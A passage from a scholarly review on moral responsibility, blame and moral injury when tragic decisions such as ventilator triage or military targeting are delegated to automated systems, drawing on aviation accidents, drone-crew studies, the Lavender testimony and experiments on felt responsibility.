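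Someone also has to decide how much a certificate covers. A triage system may handle hundreds of allocations, and in many of them one patient may have almost no chance of benefiting from a ventilator. Those cases have a right answer, so a mistake in one is not tragic in Danaher's sense. Certifying the whole system as a solution to tragic choices would give the board an excuse for errors it should investigate.

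An independent panel with patients' representatives would be more trustworthy than the board. But its members would be responsible for the certificate, and a family could ask them why they thought the board had no better option. This might be a lighter burden than choosing between two patients, since the panel would judge a policy rather than a person. Still, Danaher's safeguard would work only if some people remained willing to answer for the delegation.

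### What each person would owe the family

Suppose the system decides alone and works as its designers intended. The board tested it carefully and adopted it openly, and the clinician on duty connected the ventilator to the 50-year-old. The 80-year-old has died, and nobody was careless. Several of these philosophers wrote about other kinds of cases, so some entries below extend their views.

| View | Hospital board | Clinician | Developer |
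|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Explanation of why it delegated | Nothing | Nothing |
| Di Nucci | Whatever it would owe if it had chosen the patient itself, including an explanation | Nothing for a decision she did not delegate | Nothing unless the system was faulty |
| Tigard; Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | No blame | No blame | No blame |
| Kiener | Explanation, perhaps an apology | Explanation of her own part | Explanation of its own part |
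| Goetze | Not covered | Not covered | Acceptance of responsibility, probably with an explanation and apology |
| Rubel and colleagues | Honest account of its reasons | Honest account of any part she played | Honest account of what it built and claimed |

Nobody in the table deserves blame merely because the machine made the choice, unless Di Nucci would also blame a board that had chosen the patient itself. The main disagreement is over who must talk to the family and how much they must say. Responsibility for repair is harder to assign, because nothing can restore the patient. A fund might support her dependants, and the board could show the family that it has reconsidered its budget or rule.

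The answers change if someone was careless or dishonest. If the board had skipped the tests to save money, Di Nucci, Kiener, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could all blame it, and Königs would see no responsibility gap. If the developer had concealed a known fault, it would deserve blame and should help pay for the harm. The clinician could still truthfully say she had no way of knowing, though a grieving family might not believe her.

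## The case that delegation creates new burdens for operators

Some researchers expect delegation to move the burden of a tragic choice onto whoever works closest to the system, such as the clinician who connects the ventilator. Other people may blame her for a decision she hardly influenced, or she may blame herself, or both. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and war.

### The moral crumple zone

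A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that automated systems can reverse this, so that a person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it disengaged and left the pilots in control. The software that normally stops a pilot from stalling the plane also switched off. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose and stalled the plane. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but by then it was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning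 came back. The controls also did not show either pilot what the other was doing. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the system gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the tubes on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

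Elish traces part of the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This autopilot had not malfunctioned by that standard, so officially only the crew could have failed. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

The pilots made a serious mistake. They were above 30,000 feet, with room to recover, and Elish accepts that they should have known how. She objects to the blame falling mainly on them, because designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the pilots could see and do. So a person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault and still receive far more than their share of the blame.

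People do not always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software fault made it report an error, as if it had delivered no radiation, so technicians gave further doses. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could not have known that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain.

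If that explanation is right, a little control may be worse for an operator than none. A nurse who connects a ventilator because a system has assigned it is in a similar position to a Therac-25 technician. A physician who has ninety seconds to object before the assignment takes effect is closer to the Air France pilots, because the family can ask why she didn't stop it. Under Danaher's argument, operators get full relief only when the system decides alone, and their risk of unfair blame may be highest when it decides almost alone.

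Elish's cases show that this pattern occurs but not how common it is. They all involve accidents, whereas in a tragic choice a patient will die even if the system works as intended, though a grieving family may not distinguish such a death from an accident.

### Responsibility without control

Elish focuses mainly on how other people assign blame, while Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, focuses on the operator's own experience. He told Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, that moral injury could arise "from too little agency or from nominal responsibility without genuine control."

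Suppose an army uses AI to find targets faster, and an officer must approve each attack. The decisions are formally hers, but she doesn't have time to check the system's reasoning, and her commanders expect her to keep up. If an attack kills the wrong people, she knows that it needed her approval, but also that she never really made up her mind. She can't defend the decision as her own or tell herself that somebody else made it.

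The philosopher Jai Galliott, whom Alexander quotes, similarly suggests that a system may morally injure operators if it stops them from overseeing a killing in line with their own values. The officer might also feel betrayed, in Shay's sense, by commanders who required her to check but gave her no time to do it. US Army chaplains in Europe and Africa discussed this pressure at a conference in September 2026. According to Campbell, their training covered the possibility that automated systems will leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of their actions.

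### The Lavender testimony

The best-known account of people working under such pressure comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They said a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

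According to the officers, the army checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then allowed staff to rely on its lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, approving dozens a day, and adding only a stamp of approval. Often the only check was whether the target was a man. The officers also said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

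If these figures are right, an officer who approved 60 names in a day would spend 20 minutes on them. If her check caught none of the errors, about six would be wrong, and she would be unable to tell which. This is very close to what Kirkpatrick describes.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting supported part of the testimony. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but maintained that its conduct was lawful. The reporting does not settle how carefully officers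 checked Lavender's names.

The testimony is ambiguous about moral burden. Officers who take such a story to a journalist presumably have misgivings, but one of them trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and said that the machine's coldness made the work easier. Danaher would expect this relief, and it would alarm Schwarz. We can't infer how other officers felt from six who chose to speak, and an officer who found the work easy at the time may still feel guilty years later.

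### Whether autonomous weapons would spare soldiers

In these cases a person still approves the attack, but some writers expect moral injury to decline if weapons select and attack targets by themselves. Scharre wrote that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing. He thought this would be better, judged by results alone, but he also thinks that someone should bear the moral burden of war. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and argue that armies have an ethical duty to use such weapons instead of people because this would reduce war-related trauma.

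Alexander objects to these writers' assumption that operators will feel little moral connection to what their weapons do. He thinks operators may instead become morally *enmeshed* with their weapons, meaning they feel responsible for killings the machine chose. He expects this danger to be greatest when a weapon breaks the laws of war, for example by attacking civilians.

His most useful comparison is with a Marine company commander. She trains her Marines but cannot control what each one does once she has sent them out. If one of them murders a prisoner, she feels burdened by it and may even be legally accountable. So people can carry a burden for killings they neither chose nor could have stopped at the time. Ramos, who took responsibility when his platoon fired on the wrong location, shows how readily a commander may accept such a burden, although unlike the company commander, he had authorised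 the shooting himself.

An operator's burden could be lighter or heavier than a commander's. A junior operator may simply launch the weapon that her superiors have given her, which gives her less reason to feel responsible than a commander who chose how to train and supervise her Marines. But the operator can't share the blame with a machine the way the commander can share it with the Marine who pulled the trigger, and the people who designed the machine may be thousands of miles away.

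Alexander also draws on the idea of *moral luck*, which is that people often judge one another for things that depend partly on factors outside their control. Suppose two operators launch identical weapons after identical checks. One weapon destroys a tank, and the other kills a family whose van it misidentified as a military vehicle. Both operators made the same decision, but only the second is likely to be troubled by it. Alexander compares her to Williams's lorry driver and to someone whose self-driving car kills a pedestrian while she is a passenger in it.

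This makes it plausible that operators would feel something like agent-regret. It is less clear whether they would suffer moral injury, because moral injury requires lasting harm and many people who feel terrible about an accident recover.

Alexander's remaining argument is that soldiers could become so attached to an autonomous weapon that they feel its actions as their own. He infers this from bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, sometimes held funeral-like rituals for destroyed ones, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. But one of the papers he cites, by Victoria Groom and colleagues, suggests that people respond to autonomous robots much as they respond to other people, whereas a robot they steer themselves can feel like part of them. If so, soldiers should identify more strongly with a remotely controlled drone than with a weapon that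 chooses its own targets. A soldier who sees the weapon as a teammate might also blame it for what it does.

Alexander calls his article a "theoretical exploration" and compares it to engineers' search for possible failures in a structure nobody has built yet. He has no data on operators of autonomous weapons, and he claims only that some of them will be morally injured.

That claim is compatible with Scharre's. Suppose 100 soldiers fight a battle and 10 per cent of them suffer moral injury. If ten operators could fight it with autonomous weapons, and 30 per cent of them suffered moral injury, the number injured would fall from ten to three even though each operator faced three times the risk. With a tenth of the personnel, the total would rise only if each person's risk were more than ten times as high, or if governments fought more often because they needed fewer soldiers. Both are possible,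 but Alexander's argument does not show that either is likely.

### The paradox of distance

Drone crews offer the closest available evidence. They kill from thousands of miles away and face no physical danger, and many people assumed this would make killing feel like a game. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal" (Army Times, 2026), and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

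Kirkpatrick describes a "paradox of distance," in which operators are far from the people they kill but can watch them closely. In his hypothetical example, an operator watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening, and later takes part in a strike that kills him. Lee, a British academic, observed two Royal Air Force squadrons that fly armed Reaper drones and conducted 90 interviews with members of the Reaper community between 2016 and 2018. His *The Distance Paradox* compares the view through a Reaper's camera at full magnification to what a First World War pilot saw from about 100 yards. Second World War bomber crews were much nearer to the people they killed than Reaper crews are, but could not see them as individuals.

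A study by Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, supports the crews' accounts. About 74 per cent of the drone pilots he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the figure hardly varied with their previous jobs or combat experience. Such a reaction may be healthy, however, and is not the same as moral injury.

Some of the distress comes from watching violence rather than from deciding to kill. One sensor operator told Lee about helping on a three-day school trip. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work watching someone behead a prisoner, and he could do nothing to stop it. Having a machine take over the firing would not have spared him that if somebody still had to watch the screen.

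How much of the paradox carries over to autonomous weapons therefore depends on what operators see. Alexander imagines an operator who launches a swarm of drones from another continent and follows the results on screen. That operator might be in much the same position as a Reaper crew. But Lee also describes the Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that aircrew can release more than 500 kilometres from a target chosen in advance, and he thinks it distances them psychologically as well as physically. An operator who launched an autonomous weapon into an area and never saw who died there might feel as little as those aircrew do.

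### Post-traumatic stress among drone crews

Most available studies of drone crews measure post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rather than moral injury. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed US Air Force crews. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) covered only personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the medical records of enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) surveyed Israeli operators by questionnaire.

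| Study | Drone personnel | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 | Published rates for troops returning from deployment (10–18%) | 4.3% met the symptom criteria for PTSD |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2019 | 715 | Within the sample | 6.15% met the symptom criteria |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 | About 675,700 other enlisted soldiers | 3.3% had a PTSD diagnosis, against 6.9% of the others |
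| Gal and colleagues | 41 | More and less experienced operators | No clinical PTSD, but more distress among experienced operators |

The later of the two Air Force surveys left out anyone who had not witnessed a traumatic event and used newer diagnostic criteria, so the rise from 4.3 to 6.15 per cent does not show that crews were getting worse.

The Army study has by far the best comparison group. After adjusting for differences such as age, length of service and time since combat, Nelson and colleagues found that drone operators were diagnosed with PTSD at a rate 34 per cent lower than other soldiers. But diagnoses depend on someone noticing the problem. Chappelle and colleagues noted in 2014 that fewer than 1 per cent of Air Force operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their records, although 4.3 per cent reported enough symptoms to meet the criteria. In the Army, 6.2 per cent of drone operators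 were screened, compared with 9.3 per cent of other soldiers. Less screening may explain some of the drone operators' lower diagnosis rate, although Nelson and colleagues took screening into account.

The choice of comparison also matters. Drone crews look healthy compared with soldiers in general, many of whom have been in physical danger. But Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, whom Alexander quotes, found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety.

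These figures are weak evidence about guilt. PTSD typically involves fear, and someone who sits safely in Nevada may regret a great deal without having much to fear. Operators could therefore have a low rate of PTSD and a high rate of moral injury.

### Which events cause moral injury

In the 2019 Air Force survey, crew members were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had seen more bystanders die, and if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Feeling responsible may have caused the symptoms, but people who are already unwell may also blame themselves more. Working more than 50 hours a week was another risk factor, so some of the crews' suffering probably comes from overwork.

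In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured moral injury directly in about 370 active-duty drone personnel. They asked how often each person had been exposed to 16 kinds of remote combat event and how much support each got from peers and leaders. They then compared the answers with scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale, divided into witnessing wrongs, committing them and suffering betrayal.

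Exposure to combat events was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support was. Events involving non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had especially strong effects, particularly on witnessing scores. Support from leaders mattered most for feelings of betrayal. Tests of whether support softened the effect of combat events produced two to three times as many statistically significant results as would be expected by chance, but the pattern was complicated, and support did not always help.

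These findings fit the view that people can suffer both from what they feel responsible for and from what they merely watch. They are weaker evidence of lasting harm. The scale covers events that people consider wrong or a betrayal, so higher scores among those who had seen more violence are not surprising. The study also reports no rate of moral injury and has no comparison group of soldiers in other jobs.

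All these studies share a more basic limitation as evidence about delegation, because drone crews aim and fire the weapons themselves. C4ISRNET (2015) reported that Campo found 22 cases in which pilots were authorised to fire but held back because they thought that the situation did not call for it or that the strike would do too much collateral damage. These pilots had control over whether to fire. Drone crews' experience shows that distance does not remove the moral burden of killing, but it can't show what happens when a machine makes the decision.

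### What a study would have to measure

Kirkpatrick cautions that it is still unclear whether AI increases moral injury, and he wants the military to test how different systems affect the people who operate them. The US defence law for 2026 may provide a start. It requires a study of how common moral injury, post-traumatic stress, burnout and other conditions are among drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025). Task & Purpose adds that the study would include targeting staff and examine the effects of watching lethal strikes remotely. Including targeting staff is a good idea because their work is closest to what the Lavender officers described.

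But a survey could find a lot of moral injury among these people without showing that AI caused any of it. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who do the same job with and without an AI system. If an army introduced a system one unit at a time, researchers could test everybody beforehand and then follow both the units that had received it and those still waiting.

Studies of operators would need to follow people for years, including those who left. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that troops who kill from a distance may not come to terms with it until long after their service. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that personnel with the most injurious experiences may be the most likely to leave, so studying only the remaining crews would understate the harm.

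Job titles would not reliably show how much control people have. One officer who "approves" targets may have an hour to decide, access to the underlying intelligence and a commander who accepts refusals, while another has 20 seconds and a quota. Researchers would need records of how long each person spent on a decision, what information she opened, how often she rejected the system's recommendation and what happened when she did. They could compare these records with how much control she thought she had and how responsible she felt. If Kirkpatrick is right, moral injury should be most common among people who feel very responsible but have little real control. If Danaher's reasoning extends to war, people who hand over more of the decision should feel less responsible and less guilty.

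Researchers would also have to record what each operator saw and whether she ever learned who had died. Otherwise they might credit an AI system with relief that came from switching off the video. They should report harm to operators per attack as well as per person, because a faster system might let one officer approve ten times as many attacks. Her total distress could then rise even if each attack troubled her less.

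A reliable answer would take a lot of people. Suppose that 6 per cent of operators without AI suffer moral injury, and that researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 9 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula gives the number they would need in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{(0.09-0.06)^2} \approx 1{,}205$$

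That is about 2,400 people in all, more than twice as many as answered the 2014 Air Force survey. Researchers could use fewer if they scored the severity of guilt and shame instead of counting cases, as long as they also checked whether the feelings lasted.

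## Experiments on guilt, blame and felt responsibility

Unlike the surveys of drone crews, experiments let researchers assign some people to decide with a machine and others without one, then compare them. Researchers have asked whether people feel less responsible when a machine is involved, and whether others blame them less. The answers could differ, since a physician might feel relieved that a system chose the 50-year-old, while the 80-year-old's family blamed the physician more for accepting its choice.

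Most experimenters have measured felt responsibility or blame rather than guilt. Many have used choices with a right answer, such as how to stop a drone from crashing, so their results are only indirect evidence about tragic choices.

### The moral buffer and automation bias

The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer interface can act as a *moral buffer*, which lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. She was writing about weapons and medical devices. Someone who confirms a strike that software has recommended may be a thousand miles from the target, see symbols instead of people, and tell herself that the system is in charge.

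Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off self-criticism to do something reprehensible. The buffer is part of the equipment or procedure, so it can affect people who have no wish to do wrong, though it may also make disengagement easier.

Much of Cummings's evidence concerns distance rather than computers. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an authority figure told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, against 35 per cent when they could not. But the paradox of distance among drone crews suggests that a screen may be a poor buffer if it shows people enough of the harm they cause.

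Her other mechanism, *automation bias*, is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and ignore, or fail to look for, evidence against it. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated instructions even though they could have checked them. In a later experiment, Skitka's team made some people justify how they had handled a flight simulation. These people made fewer such errors and performed better overall.

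Automation bias affects what people decide, while a moral buffer affects how they feel about the decision. A physician could follow a bad recommendation without thinking and feel terrible afterwards, or she could make the choice she would have made anyway but feel less responsible because a machine recommended it too. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the two can combine. In their account of moral buffering, people defer to a machine, often unconsciously, because they will feel less guilty if things go wrong. If so, the wish to avoid guilt could itself cause bad decisions.

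### One option or several

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos in which the drone got into difficulty and the screen displayed six possible responses. Different groups could choose from six, four, two or one of these, because a simulated AI system greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick a response or reject them all. In the last video, every response led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

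People with one available response felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so the system could cut the choice from six responses to two without a detectable effect. Accuracy in the earlier videos also improved only when a single response remained, so the arrangement that prevented the most crashes also made people feel least responsible.

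Every response failed in the last video, so people with six options had no more control over the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have. A hospital could presumably keep a physician feeling responsible by showing her two names when only one patient had any chance of getting the ventilator. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

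The experiment supports the suspicion that a physician who sees only one name will feel less burdened. But the drone carried parcels, nobody was hurt, and most of the situations had a correct response, so the choice was not tragic. Participants answered a single question about their own responsibility soon after the crash, and the paper reports no results on guilt. It is also unclear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract says that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, while the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

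### Deciding with advice and without it

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a tragic choice. 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots who had to decide whether to attack. In the morally difficult scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. Other scenarios had an obvious answer. Everyone made decisions both with and without an AI recommendation, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt for the decision on a scale from −100 to 100.

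The average responsibility rating was 75.22 without AI advice and 69.11 with it. The difference was statistically clear but small, about 6 points on a 200-point scale, and people who had advice still felt strongly responsible. The shorter time limit also lowered the average, from 73.26 to 70.82. In the morally difficult scenarios it fell from 73.82 to 70.28. Some of the relief people get from AI on a battlefield may therefore come from haste. The officers who described using Lavender, for example, also had very little time.

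Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on people's decisions, which came from the type of scenario. If the advice barely changed those decisions but made people feel less responsible, that looks more like a moral buffer than automation bias.

The same team ran a related experiment with cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). As before, participants said they felt less responsible when working with AI, this time with both systems tested. The team also measured sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Psychologists often measure this indirectly by asking people how much time seemed to pass between an action and its result, because the gap tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the result. On the team's indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency rose in morally difficult situations. The rise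 came with more difficult choices, not with the use of AI, so it does not show that people who work with AI feel more in control than they say. But it suggests that asking people how responsible they feel may miss part of how a hard choice affects them.

Some people who follow a machine do not feel that they have shared the decision. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who had seen an AI's reasoning described it as a guide or a confirmation, but considered the moral decision their own. One recalled feeling "that there was no one beside me." Some participants who had faced a group of people described pressure and tension. These are interview answers, and people may like to think of themselves as independent. If the answers are accurate, an AI can influence people's choices while leaving them feeling that they chose alone, which is the opposite of what a moral buffer would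 do.

### A machine as a colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people can assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had done something wrong, but the story didn't indicate which member was to blame. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for that employee. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

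| Experiment | What went wrong | Who judged | Share with a human colleague | Share with an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination against applicants | The employee | 41 | 48 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | An observer | 51 | 65 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An observer | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not repay | The employee | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | Discrimination against applicants | The employee | 45 | 56 |
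| 4 | Discrimination against applicants | An observer | 55 | 64 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the human a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as having less autonomy, or freedom to choose what it does. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility and may have chosen ratings that fitted their verdict, which weakens this evidence. Further tests did not support two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth or that people think it lacks a mind.

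The slider makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about moral burden. It records shares, so responsibility taken from one team member must go to the other. Suppose that an employee feels 60 out of 100 responsible for a mistake and considers her colleague equally responsible. Her share is half. With an AI system she might feel only 40 out of 100 responsible and give the machine 20, which would raise her share to two-thirds:

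$$\frac{60}{60+60} = 50\% \qquad \frac{40}{40+20} \approx 67\%$$

She would then feel less responsible than before, even though her share had gone up. Separate ratings for each team member would show whether this happens.

None of the choices was tragic, because each involved a wrong or a mistake that the team should have avoided. The participants also only imagined the situations. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so they had not publicly committed to their analyses beforehand. Still, the same pattern appeared in all four experiments, among observers as well as participants who imagined being employees. The observers' answers match what we would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

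### Whether others are more lenient

An older laboratory experiment points the other way. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested 149 people at a German university in 2019. Participants solved logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another person for some participants and a machine for others. The researchers programmed the machine to make as many errors as the people in the room, so neither kind of delegate was better at the task.

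Each participant could then raise or lower the pay of the person who had made this decision for them by up to 40 units (€4). They stated in advance what they would do, depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the outcome was good or bad. When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference to the rewards. The table shows the average rewards after a bad outcome.

| Group | Person used their own work | Person delegated | Difference |
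|---|---|---|---|
| Human delegate | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine delegate | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the difference for the machine was statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.041. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person. However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The direct comparison is between the rewards for people who delegated to a machine and those who delegated to a person. Dividing that difference by its standard error, using the spreads and group sizes in the paper, gives:

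$$\frac{12.96-8.26}{\sqrt{24.44^2/73+21.56^2/76}} \approx \frac{4.70}{3.78} \approx 1.2$$

The usual threshold is about 2, so the experiment is weak evidence that machines shift blame better than people do. The benefit was also worth less than 50 cents, and participants did not clearly try to exploit it. About 56 per cent delegated when they could delegate to a machine and 46 per cent when they could delegate to a person, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

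According to the paper's abstract, decision-makers rid themselves of guilt, but the experiment measured what other people paid them, not how they felt. The choices were also not tragic, because each puzzle had a correct answer.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had received advice from an AI or a human before behaving selfishly or generously. When someone followed selfish advice, participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7), but punished the person about equally in both cases. A human colleague also took on more of the responsibility in the bank experiments.

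People blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree in two experiments reported in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021). The 400 participants judged cases adapted from real bail decisions that involved COMPAS. They expected both AI and human agents to justify their decisions, but were more inclined to give humans forward-looking responsibility, such as the duty to protect a defendant's rights. This complicates Danaher's view that delegation brings relief mainly by removing forward-looking responsibility. If people are reluctant to assign that duty to a machine, they may go on assigning it to whoever works beside it. The study did not test this directly, because it compared an AI with a human in the same role and did not ask what duties remained for a person who had delegated.

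People may also react differently to a tragic choice between lives than to a bail decision. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* concerns imagined crashes in which a car must sacrifice either its driver or pedestrians. Observers condemned an AI driver more strongly than a human one, perhaps because they thought it could only follow its programming. The physician might welcome this reaction if it directed the anger of the 80-year-old's family at the system. But the family could also be angrier with her for letting a machine decide, and the experiment didn't test this because it compared only the two drivers.

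### Advice about who should die

Several experiments have tested whether a machine can change people's answers to tragic dilemmas. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months working on command exercises with an adviser. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to sacrifice soldiers, civilians or some of each. They chose one of five options, chose again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and made a final choice after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

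After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the second piece of advice, and about half of the 30 ended where they had started. The experiment had no group without an adviser, so some cadets might have changed their answers because they had to think about the question again. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate difference in influence between robot and human advisers.

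The cadets' explanations are more relevant to moral burden. Some wrote that they had chosen the fewest deaths, and others that soldiers had accepted the risks of war and civilians had not. Never more than 8 per cent of the answers said that the cadet was just following the adviser. One cadet with a robot adviser called it "a computer program" that "does not know moral correctness." Cadets could easily have used the machine as an excuse, but very few did. However, nobody asked them how responsible or guilty they felt, and there were no real deaths to feel guilty about.

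Other experiments also show that a machine can influence people without their regarding it as a moral authority. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments about sacrificing one life to save five, whether or not it came with an argument. In a dissertation, Wolff tested nine sacrificial dilemmas and found that advice from AI and from humans had about the same effect. Advice to respect moral rules made people more likely to do so, but advice to save the greater number had little effect. The cadets responded differently to their first piece of advice, so a recommendation's influence probably depends on the dilemma and the people as well as on its source.

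A machine may have no influence on people who can see the situation for themselves. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide in each case whether to shoot. The stranger might be carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. Some videos had text labels, either correct or incorrect, that imitated the output of an AI system that identifies objects. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision.

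*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the experiment in more detail. The first 54 cadets saw clear videos, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that these cadets had not needed help, so they darkened and blurred the videos for another 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no detectable effect. Cadets mostly remained confident even when they were wrong. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake.

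The result is less conclusive for the blurred videos. In one blurred scenario, where an armed stranger wore military clothing, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 87 per cent with incorrect labels and 70 per cent with none. This difference is large and rather strange, but with only 27 cadets it could easily have arisen by chance, so the experiment could also have missed real effects.

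This result is a problem for both of Cummings's mechanisms, because a system that people ignore cannot mislead them or relieve them of responsibility. But a "rifle" label is much less than a recommendation to shoot, and a physician cannot check a predicted chance of survival by looking at the patient. The choice was also not tragic, since there was a correct answer each time under the rules of engagement. The researchers did not measure guilt.

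### What people do with a machine's help

People may not admit, or even notice, that a machine eases their conscience about a decision, but their behaviour could reveal it. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person. Participants were more likely to involve the AI if they thought it bore more of the responsibility. Generous people, who presumably feel worse about being selfish, involved it more often than selfish people did. These results fit the idea that people use machines to relieve their consciences. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who already intended to keep more money may have been more likely to use it.

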